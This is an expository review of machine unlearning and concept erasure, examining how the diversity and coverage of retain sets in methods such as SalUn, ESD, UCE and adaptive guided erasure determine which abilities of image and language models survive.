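# Retain-set diversity in machine unlearning: how the choice of retained examples decides what survives

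## Unlearning, retain sets and the two meanings of alignment

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen concept, behaviour or body of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of data protection law and its "right to be forgotten", and now also covers copyright and harmful content. A developer may want an image generator to stop producing nudity or imitating a living painter, or a language model to stop answering questions about a private person. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Researchers also use the term "concept erasure" for removing a visual concept from an image generator.

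Ko, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, argued that a retain set made from a single text prompt causes an image model's pictures to match their prompts less well, and that varied prompts largely prevent this. They tentatively explained that the lack of diversity "might lead to overfitting", meaning that the model fits the few retained examples at the expense of everything else.

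### Why a small sample has to stand for the rest

The clean way to remove something from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats retraining as the gold standard for unlearning, but leaves it out of the experiments on a large image generator because it takes too much compute. Training version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took 150,000 GPU-hours on a collection of 5 billion images from which its developers had filtered explicit pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 4,703 prompts known to draw out inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older version 1.4 and 417 from the filtered version 2.0. Retraining on filtered data only roughly halved the number of flagged images, presumably because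 the filter missed many explicit pictures.

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that fully retraining a language model is generally infeasible because of the scale of the data, and that outside auditors cannot see proprietary training sets at all. Without a retrained model, there is no natural baseline for judging the unlearned model.

In the formal definition, the training data $D$ splits into the forget set $D_f$ and everything else, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. Using all of $D_r$ during unlearning would require much of the computation that unlearning is meant to avoid, so in practice people use a sample, which they also call the retain set. Ko and colleagues used 450 images, one per cent of those in the retained classes, when they removed one class from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. For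 Stable Diffusion, they used 800 image-prompt pairs to represent everything the model can draw apart from what was being removed.

The retain set need not come from the training data. Ko and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate its own retain pictures. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removed knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from language models and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text, as the retain set. Benchmarks come with a retain set, which hides how hard it is to choose one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, expect that finding a suitable retain set outside their benchmark will be a challenge in itself. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps 400 non-target examples out of the unlearning procedure and tests on them, because a real project could not go through all its non-target data.

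### The common objective

Most of the methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The forget term is small when the model does badly on the forget set or gives harmless substitute answers there. The retain term is small when the model still does well on the retain set. It is usually the ordinary training loss on those examples, but it can instead measure how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much retain-set performance the developer will give up for a given amount of forgetting. Some papers put the weight on the forget term instead, which controls the same trade-off.

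The simplest forget term is the ordinary loss with a minus sign, so training raises the loss instead of lowering it. Researchers call this gradient ascent, and it fails quickly when used alone. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried this on a language model in *Negative Preference Optimization*, general performance dropped to zero, a brief gain in forgetting disappeared, and the model ended up producing gibberish. They attribute this to the loss having no upper limit. Even after the model has forgotten an example, each step pushes about as hard as before, so the weights keep drifting indefinitely.

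A retain term counteracts this, and Maini and colleagues found that methods with one did better than methods without, although the model still lost some general performance under every method they tried. But the term includes only the examples in the retain set. If a developer wants the model to keep drawing bridges and no retained picture has a bridge in it, nothing in the objective directly preserves that ability. It survives only to the extent that the weights behind it are also used for something in the set. This is why coverage, meaning how much of what the model should keep is represented in the retain set, matters.

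### What unlearning does to an image model and to a language model

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to take noise out of pictures. Training takes a picture with its caption (Stable Diffusion first compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent), mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over pictures and noise levels:

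$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

To make a picture from a user's prompt, the program starts with pure noise, which the network removes a little at a time. At each step, the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely. The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers, and several unlearning methods change only those layers. During unlearning, the retain term is typically the same loss used to train the network, computed on the retained picture-prompt pairs. Each retained example therefore ties a picture to the wording of its prompt, and a retain set with only one wording ties all its pictures to that wording.

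For language models, the standard unlearning exercise uses questions and answers. TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the pairs so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then have it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The loss is computed only on the answer, and it is higher when the model gives a lower probability to each token (a word or a piece of one), given the question and the answer so far. Each update raises the loss on a forget pair and lowers it on a retain pair. To limit computation, the procedure draws one random retain pair for each forget pair. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the unlearned authors, but the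 result is often worse than that. Asked about the future of one such author, a model that had gone through two passes of unlearning began a sentence about a book series and then got stuck repeating the word "running".

### Six methods

Gradient difference is the simplest form of the common objective, which is to minimise the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues devised negative preference optimisation (NPO) to replace the forget-set term. The NPO loss is bounded below, and its gradient on an example shrinks as the model becomes unlikely to produce that example.

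Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a language model's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations on forget text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those on retain text close to their original values. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) credits the method to Li and colleagues. Another version of their paper calls it CUT and computes the direction from prompts that address the model as a novice or as an expert.

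SalUn, an unlearning method for image models, finds the weights that most affect the forget loss, by default half of the model's weights, and updates only those. It then trains the model to respond to the forgotten concept's prompt as it would to a different prompt. The training loss also includes a second term, the ordinary diffusion loss on a retain set.

ESD, or erased stable diffusion, trains a copy of the model without a retain set or any pictures. The copy learns to predict, for the concept's name, what the frozen original would predict when steered away from that concept. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the others. UCE, or unified concept editing, solves one least-squares problem for new cross-attention weights instead of training step by step (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*).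 The new weights redirect an erased name, such as a painter's, to an anchor concept such as "art", while the names on a list of preserved concepts keep their old outputs. That list serves as a retain set made of words instead of pictures. Both methods date from 2023 and are still used for comparison. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses both.

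### Text-image alignment and safety alignment

"Alignment" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and readers from AI safety will probably misread it in the title of Ko and colleagues' paper.

Text-image alignment is how well a generated picture matches its prompt. In the UCE experiments, it fell as Gandikota and colleagues erased more artists from Stable Diffusion. They tested the model with captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, which were not chosen for any connection to those artists. The original model scored 31.32, and the score fell to 30.08 with 100 artists erased, 21.06 with 500 and 16.79 with 1,000. The list of preserved artists shrank from 999 names to none as the list of erased artists grew, so the drop reflects both more erasing and less protection.

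Safety alignment is a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. For example, such a model declines to explain how to synthesise anthrax. Li and colleagues describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse, but they want to remove the knowledge itself because attackers can get around refusals with adversarial prompts. A model that began to explain anthrax synthesis after unlearning a set of copyrighted novels would have lost safety alignment, even if it still wrote well and had its other facts right.

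The claim about diverse prompts concerns text-image alignment. Ko and colleagues worked only with image generators, and their alignment score does not measure refusals. Text-image alignment and safety alignment can move in opposite directions, since removing nudity from an image generator serves a safety purpose but may make the generator worse at following innocent prompts. Qiu and colleagues classify unlearning as a safety alignment technique because it suppresses unwanted behaviour. That describes the purpose of unlearning, but does not establish how an unlearning run affects refusals it was never meant to change.

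### The measures

Unlearning accuracy is the share of cases in which the forgotten class fails to appear. For an image generator, the experimenter asks for the forgotten class and counts the pictures that a separate classifier does not recognise as that class. Remaining accuracy is the share of pictures of the other classes that the classifier labels correctly. Both measures depend on the classifier. Ko and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained only on clean pictures, assigned most of the noise from an unlearned model to one of the ten classes. They instead used a classifier based on CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and added "random noise" as an eleventh option. A ruined model can also achieve perfect unlearning accuracy, so the measure means little without remaining accuracy.

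FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones; lower is better. It does not measure whether the images match their prompts. A generator that drew realistic trucks when asked for horses, and realistic horses when asked for trucks, could still have a good FID. Ko and colleagues found a milder case of this on CIFAR-10, where SalUn and gradient difference had nearly the same FID (14.40 and 14.09) but remaining accuracies of 0.434 and 0.734.

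The alignment score measures how closely a picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. The unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 0.35 on Ko and colleagues' prompts. The UCE paper's 31 is the same sort of quantity on a scale a hundred times larger. Because the two papers use different prompts, scores can be safely compared only between models within the same paper.

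Model utility is a language model's performance on what it was meant to keep. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues measure it with three sets of questions, about the retained fictional authors, real authors and general facts about the world, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. For each set they compute the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the overlap between its own answer and the right one, and a score for how strongly it prefers a correct paraphrase to wrong answers. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which a single bad result lowers sharply. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31, while the ordinary average is 0.81. TOFU also measures forget quality, using a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be distinguished, on the forget set, from a model that never saw it. Zhang and colleagues give the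 example of a model that answers every question with "I don't know", which has in a sense forgotten very well but has terrible utility. Outside TOFU, papers often report results on a general test instead, most often MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects.

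## How a single-prompt retain set leads to overfitting

To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SalUn, Fan and colleagues used the model to generate a forget set of 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and a retain set of 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The retain set was supposed to preserve everything else the model could draw, from landscapes to lettering, but all its images had the same caption.

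The clothed prompt also had a part in the forgetting, because Fan and colleagues used it as SalUn's substitute for the nude one. The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2 + \beta\, \ell(\theta; D_r)$$

where $c$ is the nude prompt, $c'$ the clothed prompt, $x_t$ a noisy picture from the forget set, and $\ell$ the ordinary diffusion loss on the clothed pictures. Fan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data.

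This loss contains no other prompts. A network could do well on both terms by ignoring its prompt and always denoising toward a clothed person. The forget term would be zero because the two predictions would be identical, and the retain term would be low because it covers only clothed people. Five epochs probably aren't enough to make a model ignore its prompt completely, but the loss doesn't penalize changes in that direction.

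Fan and colleagues' nudity test could not have caught this. They gave the unlearned model prompts known to draw out inappropriate pictures and counted exposed body parts, so a model that drew a clothed man for every prompt would have scored perfectly. SalUn produced the fewest exposed body parts of the methods they compared. Some newer work no longer uses a single pair of prompts. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, removes nudity with the 800 varied prompts that Ko and colleagues wrote, each paired with a version that leaves out the nudity.

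### How the retain loss stays low while other abilities drift

At the start of unlearning, the gradient of the retain loss should be small, because the model generated the retained images itself and should already predict the noise in them fairly well. The weight updates therefore come mostly from the forget term. These updates also change the model's predictions for many other prompts, including the clothed one, since the weights that produce a nude person presumably overlap with those that produce people, skin and rooms in general.

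The loss on the retained pictures then rises, and the retain term starts to counteract the forget term. But its gradient only changes the weights in directions that affect the prediction for a clothed person. Once those predictions are right again, the gradient fades, even if predictions for bridges or handwriting have got worse. The forget term keeps changing the weights in directions that don't affect the clothed pictures.

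*Replay on Demand* (2026) describes the same limitation in a method that mixes old text back in while training language models on new text. The method adds more old text when the loss on that text rises, so it can react only to forgetting that raises this loss. But even when the old text was a stand-in for the data that mattered, models trained this way forgot substantially less than models trained without old text.

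A large model has plenty of room for this kind of drift. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models big enough to fit all their training data exactly. Many different weight settings then fit the retain set equally well, including those of the original model, which has forgotten nothing. A low retain loss therefore does little to show which of these models the developer has. The paper's theorems don't carry over directly to diffusion models, which never predict the noise perfectly, but the ambiguity presumably does. The paper proposes looking for the simplest model that fits the retain set, and allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs on retained examples unchanged to a first approximation. This narrows the choice but still protects only the retained examples.

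Overfitting adds to this drift as the model makes repeated passes over the retain set. The model can lower the retain loss a little further by learning what the 800 pictures happen to have in common, such as a typical pose or a plain background. Since the caption never changes, it can do this without using the caption. If the retain set had many captions, a network that ignored them would predict the noise less accurately than one that used them, so its retain loss would be higher.

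### A worked example with four weights

The following illustration shows the drift in numbers. It is a toy, with no connection to any actual image model. A linear model has four weights, all equal to 1, and its output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Three inputs stand for things to keep:

- bridges, $(1,0,0,0)$
- dogs, $(0,1,0,0)$
- chairs, $(0,0,1,0)$

Each retained input has an output of 1. The forget input, $(1,1,1,1)$, has an output of 4, which unlearning must reduce to 0. The fourth weight affects only the forget input's output.

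Many weight changes would work, and the example uses the smallest one, measured by the sum of squared changes. Ordinary gradient descent finds this solution for a linear model when it starts from the model's existing weights, a known result that *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) builds on. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes each new round of training geometrically, as a projection of the old solution onto the set of solutions for the new task.

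The forget output has to fall by 4. With nothing retained, each of the four weights drops by 1. Retaining bridges freezes the first weight, so the other three drop by 4/3 each. Retaining dogs as well freezes a second weight, so the remaining two drop by 2 each.

| Retained | New weights | Bridges | Dogs | Chairs | Total squared error on the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
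| Bridges | (1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 3.56 |
| Bridges and dogs | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1, −3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error on chairs grows with every addition to the retain set until chairs are added. The total squared error also rises before dropping to zero. The total of the unsquared errors falls at every step, from 3 to 2.67 to 2 to 0, so whether partial coverage is worse overall depends on which total is used. Partial coverage is worse for whatever is left out either way. A developer who looked only at the retained inputs would see perfect outputs in the last three rows.

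Real retained examples overlap more than these do. Retaining pictures of dogs, for instance, should also protect much of what the model needs for cats. The toy model also makes removal easier by giving the forget target a weight of its own. Without that fourth weight, keeping all three outputs at 1 would fix the forget output at 3, so no retain set could preserve all three and still allow the removal.

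Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that the same trade can happen in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and replays a few stored examples of old tasks to avoid forgetting them. In their smallest case, a linear model first learns examples A and B, then C. A and C are at right angles, so training on C does not disturb A, while B overlaps with both. Without replay, learning C causes errors only on B. If the model replays B while learning C, it still gets B right but makes errors on A instead. They then build a long sequence of tasks in which A keeps recurring and B occurs once. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer, but replaying B prevents this.

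This construction is adversarial, but they also have a less contrived result. For some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, and adding more of them does not always reduce it. They give two conditions under which replay does no harm. One is that there would have been no forgetting without replay, in which case unlearning would not need a retain set. The other is geometric and holds when the two tasks are far enough apart. A developer could not easily check either condition on an image generator. In their experiments, small neural networks sometimes behaved like the linear models, with the outcome depending heavily on which examples they replayed.

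### What the unlearned models drew

Ko and colleagues ran SalUn with its original settings and prompted the resulting model for images of people in various places, moods and activities, such as a melancholic person painting in an airy studio. The images were similar to one another, and men and wall backgrounds kept appearing regardless of the prompt. Prompts for nudity produced the same result. On held-out prompts, the alignment score averaged 0.312, compared with 0.352 for the original model.

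Ko and colleagues call this overfitting to the retain set. Overfitting usually shows up as a gap between scores on training examples and scores on new ones, but they don't report the scores needed to check for that gap in SalUn. They do report a second figure, 0.305 against 0.357, on what they label training prompts. However, they used those prompts to train their own method, not SalUn, so both sets of prompts were new to the SalUn model. They give no score for the clothed prompt on which SalUn was trained, though it would probably be good. For language models, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that testing a model on its own retain examples overestimates how well it has kept the rest.

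The evidence for overfitting is therefore only how the pictures look. This is decent evidence, since a clothed person in front of a plain background is roughly what one would expect the retain prompt to produce. A direct comparison between the repeated pictures and the 800 retained ones would be stronger evidence, but Ko and colleagues did not report one.

Removing Van Gogh's style gave a larger drop, from 0.348 to 0.280, and the SalUn model failed to follow prompts that named other painters. ESD, which uses no retain set, scored 0.329 on the held-out nudity prompts, so SalUn with its single-prompt retain set did no better than a method with none. This fits the worked example, in which protecting one thing pushed more of the change onto the others, but it does not prove the point, because ESD and SalUn differ in nearly every other respect.

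The most dramatic drop in held-out alignment score was on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different architecture, where SalUn lowered the score from 0.371 to 0.088. Ko and colleagues used a version with two billion parameters, about twice the size of version 1.4. The nudity detector flagged 187 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and none in the SalUn model's.

This looks like a different failure from the repetitive pictures of men in front of walls. Those pictures still scored 0.312 on version 1.4, presumably because a man in front of a wall partly matches any prompt about a person. A score of 0.088 suggests pictures with almost no relation to their prompts, which may also be why the detector found nothing. Fan and colleagues chose SalUn's settings for the older model, and Ko and colleagues mention trying several settings for the methods they compared but don't say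 which settings they tried. The collapse may therefore have more to do with how SalUn transfers to a new architecture than with its retain prompt, so it is weak evidence about diversity.

### An older finding about small rehearsal memories

Researchers in continual learning worried about this kind of overfitting well before anyone unlearned a concept from an image generator. Their equivalent of the retain set is the rehearsal memory, a small store of examples from earlier tasks that the model trains on again while it learns a new one. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) tries to explain why rehearsal works even though models memorise the stored examples. Chaudhry and colleagues had argued in 2019 that this memorisation was harmless on balance, because learning the new task kept the model from fitting the memory too narrowly.

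Verwimp and colleagues used three image-classification benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Mini-Imagenet (a subset of ImageNet), and split each into a sequence of five tasks. The model stored 50 examples per task for MNIST and 100 for the other two. Every training batch contained ten new examples and ten stored ones. After each task, they measured the loss on the first task's stored examples and on its test examples. They repeated the runs up to 100 times with different starting weights and different stored examples.

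On Mini-Imagenet, the loss on the stored examples fell to about zero, while the loss on the first task's test examples rose and kept rising as more tasks followed. Increasing the total number of stored examples from 100 to 1,000 raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after five tasks from 46.7 to 70.7 per cent. Even with a small memory, rehearsal raised average accuracy by 60 per cent on the digits, 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on Mini-Imagenet, compared with training on the new tasks alone.

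They concluded that overfitting alone does not explain the harm. A model that has memorised its stored examples could still be good at the old task, because many weight settings achieve both. They argue that training on the new task moves the model towards the edge of the region where the stored examples still have a low loss. Near that edge, the loss on a few examples is a poor guide to the loss on the whole task, which has already begun to rise.

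A simple experiment supports their explanation. After the model had finished a new task, they trained it for 10 or 20 more steps on the memory alone. If memorising were the whole problem, this should have lowered accuracy. Instead, accuracy on the digits rose from 72.9 to 82.3 per cent with the smallest memory, presumably because the extra steps moved the model back from the edge. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.7 points) and Mini-Imagenet (4.1 points).

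In unlearning, the forget term plausibly plays the role of the new task. It pushes the model to the edge of what the retained examples allow, where they are least informative about everything else. However, Verwimp and colleagues drew their stored examples at random from the old tasks, so the memories were small but varied. SalUn's retain set has eight times as many examples as they stored for any one task, but all of them share one caption. Verwimp and colleagues showed that too few examples can mislead. It is reasonable to infer that many nearly identical examples can too, but they did not test this.

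Using retain pictures that the model generated itself probably doesn't cause the overfitting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying self-generated data completely eliminated forgetting in a very small language model that learned four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. Ko and colleagues' retain pictures also came from Stable Diffusion, and their method kept a held-out alignment score of 0.350.

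### Other possible causes

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is the substitution in SalUn's forget term. If that substitution generalizes from the nude prompt to other prompts containing the word "person", the model will draw generic clothed people for all of them. Ko and colleagues' nudity-removal prompts all describe a person doing something. Overfitting to the retain prompt would produce much the same images. Because one prompt serves both the forget and retain terms, we can't tell from the images which term is responsible.

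There is also direct evidence that SalUn does damage even when its retain set is diverse. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ko and colleagues gave every method the same retain set, balanced across the nine classes to be kept. SalUn's remaining accuracy still fell far below that of gradient difference, so the retain set can't explain the gap. They suspect that SalUn's relabelling confuses the model's internal representation of the classes.

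The choice of which weights to change could matter as well. Ko and colleagues doubt that SalUn selects weights specific to one concept. For nudity, Fan and colleagues computed the selection from the nude prompt alone, which would presumably also mark many weights that the model needs for people in general. Their tests on CIFAR-10 show that the selection makes a difference. When they replaced it with a random one, the model produced noise for some of the forgotten class's pictures and drew several other classes badly. Letting 90% of the weights change removed the class but lowered picture quality, while letting only 10% change failed to remove it. They warn that the default of 50% is not right for every case.

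Ko and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to both a lack of diversity and gradient conflict, where a step that improves forgetting makes the retain loss worse. When they corrected for the conflict but kept the forget and retain sets uniform, as SalUn does, the held-out score was 0.320, hardly better than SalUn's 0.312. This suggests that the data matter a good deal even when the conflict is under control. Since both sets were uniform, the result doesn't show which one is responsible.

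The cleanest test would change only the retain prompts and keep SalUn's substitution, choice of weights and training settings. Ko and colleagues report no such run on Stable Diffusion. Without one, it is reasonable to believe that the single prompt contributed to the men and the walls, but hard to say how much of the drop from 0.352 to 0.312 it accounts for.

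## Choosing which concepts to retain in an image model

A developer has to choose which concepts to include in a small retain set. Erasing one breed of dog will probably do the most harm to what the model has learned about other breeds, so there is reason to fill the set with dogs. But the erasure may instead damage whatever the set leaves out, as in the example with four weights, which favors including a wide range of concepts.

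Methods that redirect an erased concept to another one involve a further choice. *SELECT* (2025) gives their objective in a general form:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)$$

$W$ stands for the original weights, $\Delta$ for the change to them, $f$ for the model's behaviour and $D$ for a measure of difference. The first term makes the model treat the erased concept $c_t$ as it used to treat $a$. The second keeps its behaviour on the retained concepts $C_r$ the same. Papers use "anchor" for both $a$ and the members of $C_r$, although the developer chooses them for different reasons.

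### Two similar classes or all nine

Ko and colleagues compared narrow and broad retain sets on CIFAR-10. They suspected that removing a class would most harm the classes resembling it, so retaining examples of those classes might matter most. To find the two classes nearest to each class, they averaged CLIP features over 500 pictures per class and compared the averages. They removed planes, birds and dogs in separate experiments. The narrow retain set came only from the two classes nearest to the removed one, while the broad set was the same size and had equal numbers from every remaining class.

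All the runs removed the target class completely, with an unlearning accuracy of 1.000. The rest of the model fared very differently:

| Method | Remaining accuracy, two similar classes | Remaining accuracy, all classes | FID, two similar classes | FID, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.106 | 0.201 | 156.0 | 95.3 |
| Restricted gradient | 0.205 | 0.463 | 131.2 | 47.8 |
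| Full method | 0.239 | 0.675 | 94.3 | 10.5 |

The restricted gradient is their correction for gradient conflict, and the full method is supposed to add diverse data to it.

The narrow set omits seven of the nine classes used to measure remaining accuracy. A model that drew the two retained classes perfectly and the other seven not at all would score 2/9, or 0.22, close to the full method's 0.239. Ko and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual classes, so this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the model could still draw only the two classes in the retain set.

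The experiment therefore tests coverage of categories. It provides no evidence about varied prompts because the model takes a class label instead of a prompt. It shows that retaining only similar classes works poorly, but not that including them is harmful.

The absolute numbers are hard to trust. In the main experiment, gradient difference had a remaining accuracy of 0.734 with a balanced retain set, compared with 0.201 here. Using three target classes instead of ten can't plausibly explain the gap, since the main result has a reported spread of only 0.021. Ko and colleagues also don't explain how the full method differs from the restricted gradient in this table, where both use the same retain set. Still, the broad set did better in all three rows, and by a wide margin in two.

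### Retaining whatever the erasure disturbs most

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, argue for a targeted choice of retained concepts. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 200 pictures of each of a range of other concepts, and measured how far the CLIP scores fell. Erasing "nudity" most harmed "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and had little effect on "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" mostly harmed "boat", "car" and "bus".

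Earlier methods often preserved a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string, in the hope that this would preserve everything else too. In tests by Bui and colleagues, erasing a concept hardly changed the model's output for neutral prompts, so preserving them did little to protect the concepts that were affected. When they erased "garbage truck", other concepts survived better if they preserved "road" instead of the empty prompt. Preserving "person" also helped when they erased "nudity". The best results came from searching for a new concept to preserve at every training step.

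They call this adversarial preservation. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_a}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a) - \epsilon_\theta(c_a)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the one in training, $c_e$ the concept to erase, $c_n$ a neutral prompt and $c_a$ the concept to preserve. Each training step goes as follows:

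1. Pick a concept to erase.
2. Search a word list for the concept whose noise prediction has moved furthest from the original model's.
3. Update the weights once, to redirect the erased concept to the neutral prompt and to restore the prediction for the concept just found.

Trying every word would take too long, so the method assigns weights to the words in a list and adjusts them with two gradient steps per search. Gumbel-Softmax makes the choice of word smooth enough for gradient steps to work. The list starts as 3,000 common English words, and the program keeps the 100 closest to the target in CLIP's text representation, or 50 when the target is nudity.

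The main test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet picture collection. Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once, then used a classifier to check whether the model could still generate pictures of the other five. They repeated this with four different groups of five. For the original model, the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses 97.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 79.9 per cent after adversarial preservation, compared with 66.5 for concept ablation (an older redirecting method), 56.1 for ESD and 49.5 for UCE. All four methods removed most of what they were meant to.

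The advantage was less clear for artists. UCE kept other artists' pictures slightly closer to their prompts, scoring 30.89 against 30.13, but it erased the target artist less thoroughly.

The search often finds concepts that a person wouldn't choose. During the erasure of "garbage truck", the preserved word changed from "truck" to "title" to "morning" and finally to "great". Bui and colleagues point out that the pictures produced by these words changed smoothly, so the search may be following something visual that the words describe badly. However, the result would be hard to copy into a fixed retain set, and a set written before training couldn't change as the erasure began to damage different concepts.

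Text similarity is a poor predictor of which concepts will be damaged. Apart from "naked", the empty prompt was the closest to "nudity" in CLIP's text representation, yet it was damaged least of all the concepts tested. This is also a problem for adversarial preservation, which uses the same similarity to shorten its word list. In one comparison, searching CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens instead of the common words raised the top-five figure from 83.0 to 87.2 per cent, so the original list was evidently missing useful candidates. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also starts from text similarity, but then reranks the candidates by their visual similarity to the target, as measured by CLIP.

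### Where the damage falls

A year later, in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the same group (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage more systematically. They built a test called NetFive from 25 ImageNet classes in five categories: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased the classes one at a time, redirecting each to an empty prompt, and generated 500 pictures of every class after each erasure.

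Erasing a concept damaged only a few others, mainly closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, seriously damaged the other dog classes but left most of the remaining classes intact. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity" had little effect on most of the 25 classes. Erasing one concept could also harm a second much more than erasing the second harmed the first.

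The two exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells), which got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model was already bad at both, producing the right object in only about 60 to 80 per cent of its pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". A retain set made up of concepts related to the target, such as other dog breeds when erasing a spaniel, would miss these fragile concepts.

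The main measure counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the classifier's top five guesses, which can hide small losses. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that stricter measures show weak effects on other concepts.

They also varied $a$, the concept to which the erased one is redirected. Using a synonym did the least damage but barely erased the concept. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for the English springer, still harmed the other breeds. Closely related concepts worked best, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, probably because the model has less to change when the new output resembles the old one. A good choice of $a$ can therefore leave less damage for the retain set to prevent.

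Their method, adaptive guided erasure (AGE), searches for such a related concept during training. It uses this concept as both $c_n$ and $c_a$ in the objective above, so training redirects the erased concept to the related one and also holds the related one fixed. In the Imagenette test, AGE kept the other classes recognisable 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for the original model and 79.9 per cent for adversarial preservation.

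Much of this gain seems to depend on the word list. In its object experiments, AGE searched the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include the test classes. In a separate comparison of lists, preservation was 94.4 per cent with the ImageNet names but only 85.4 per cent with common English words. A list of similar objects written by ChatGPT gave the best preservation, 96.5 per cent, but the erased classes remained recognisable in more than half the pictures. For "church", the search had picked words like "chapel" and "shrine", which are so close in meaning that preserving them also preserved churches.

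Locality also weakened when Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive classes together. They tested 25 related but unerased concepts, such as the Chihuahua and the cello, and 50 unrelated ones, such as birds and fruit. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the classifier's top five predictions included the right concept, averaged over the categories in each group.

| Concepts | Original model | ESD | AGE, common words | AGE, ImageNet names |
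|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 96.7 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 34.4 |
| Related, to be kept | 97.6 | 61.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Unrelated, to be kept | 96.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 93.7 |

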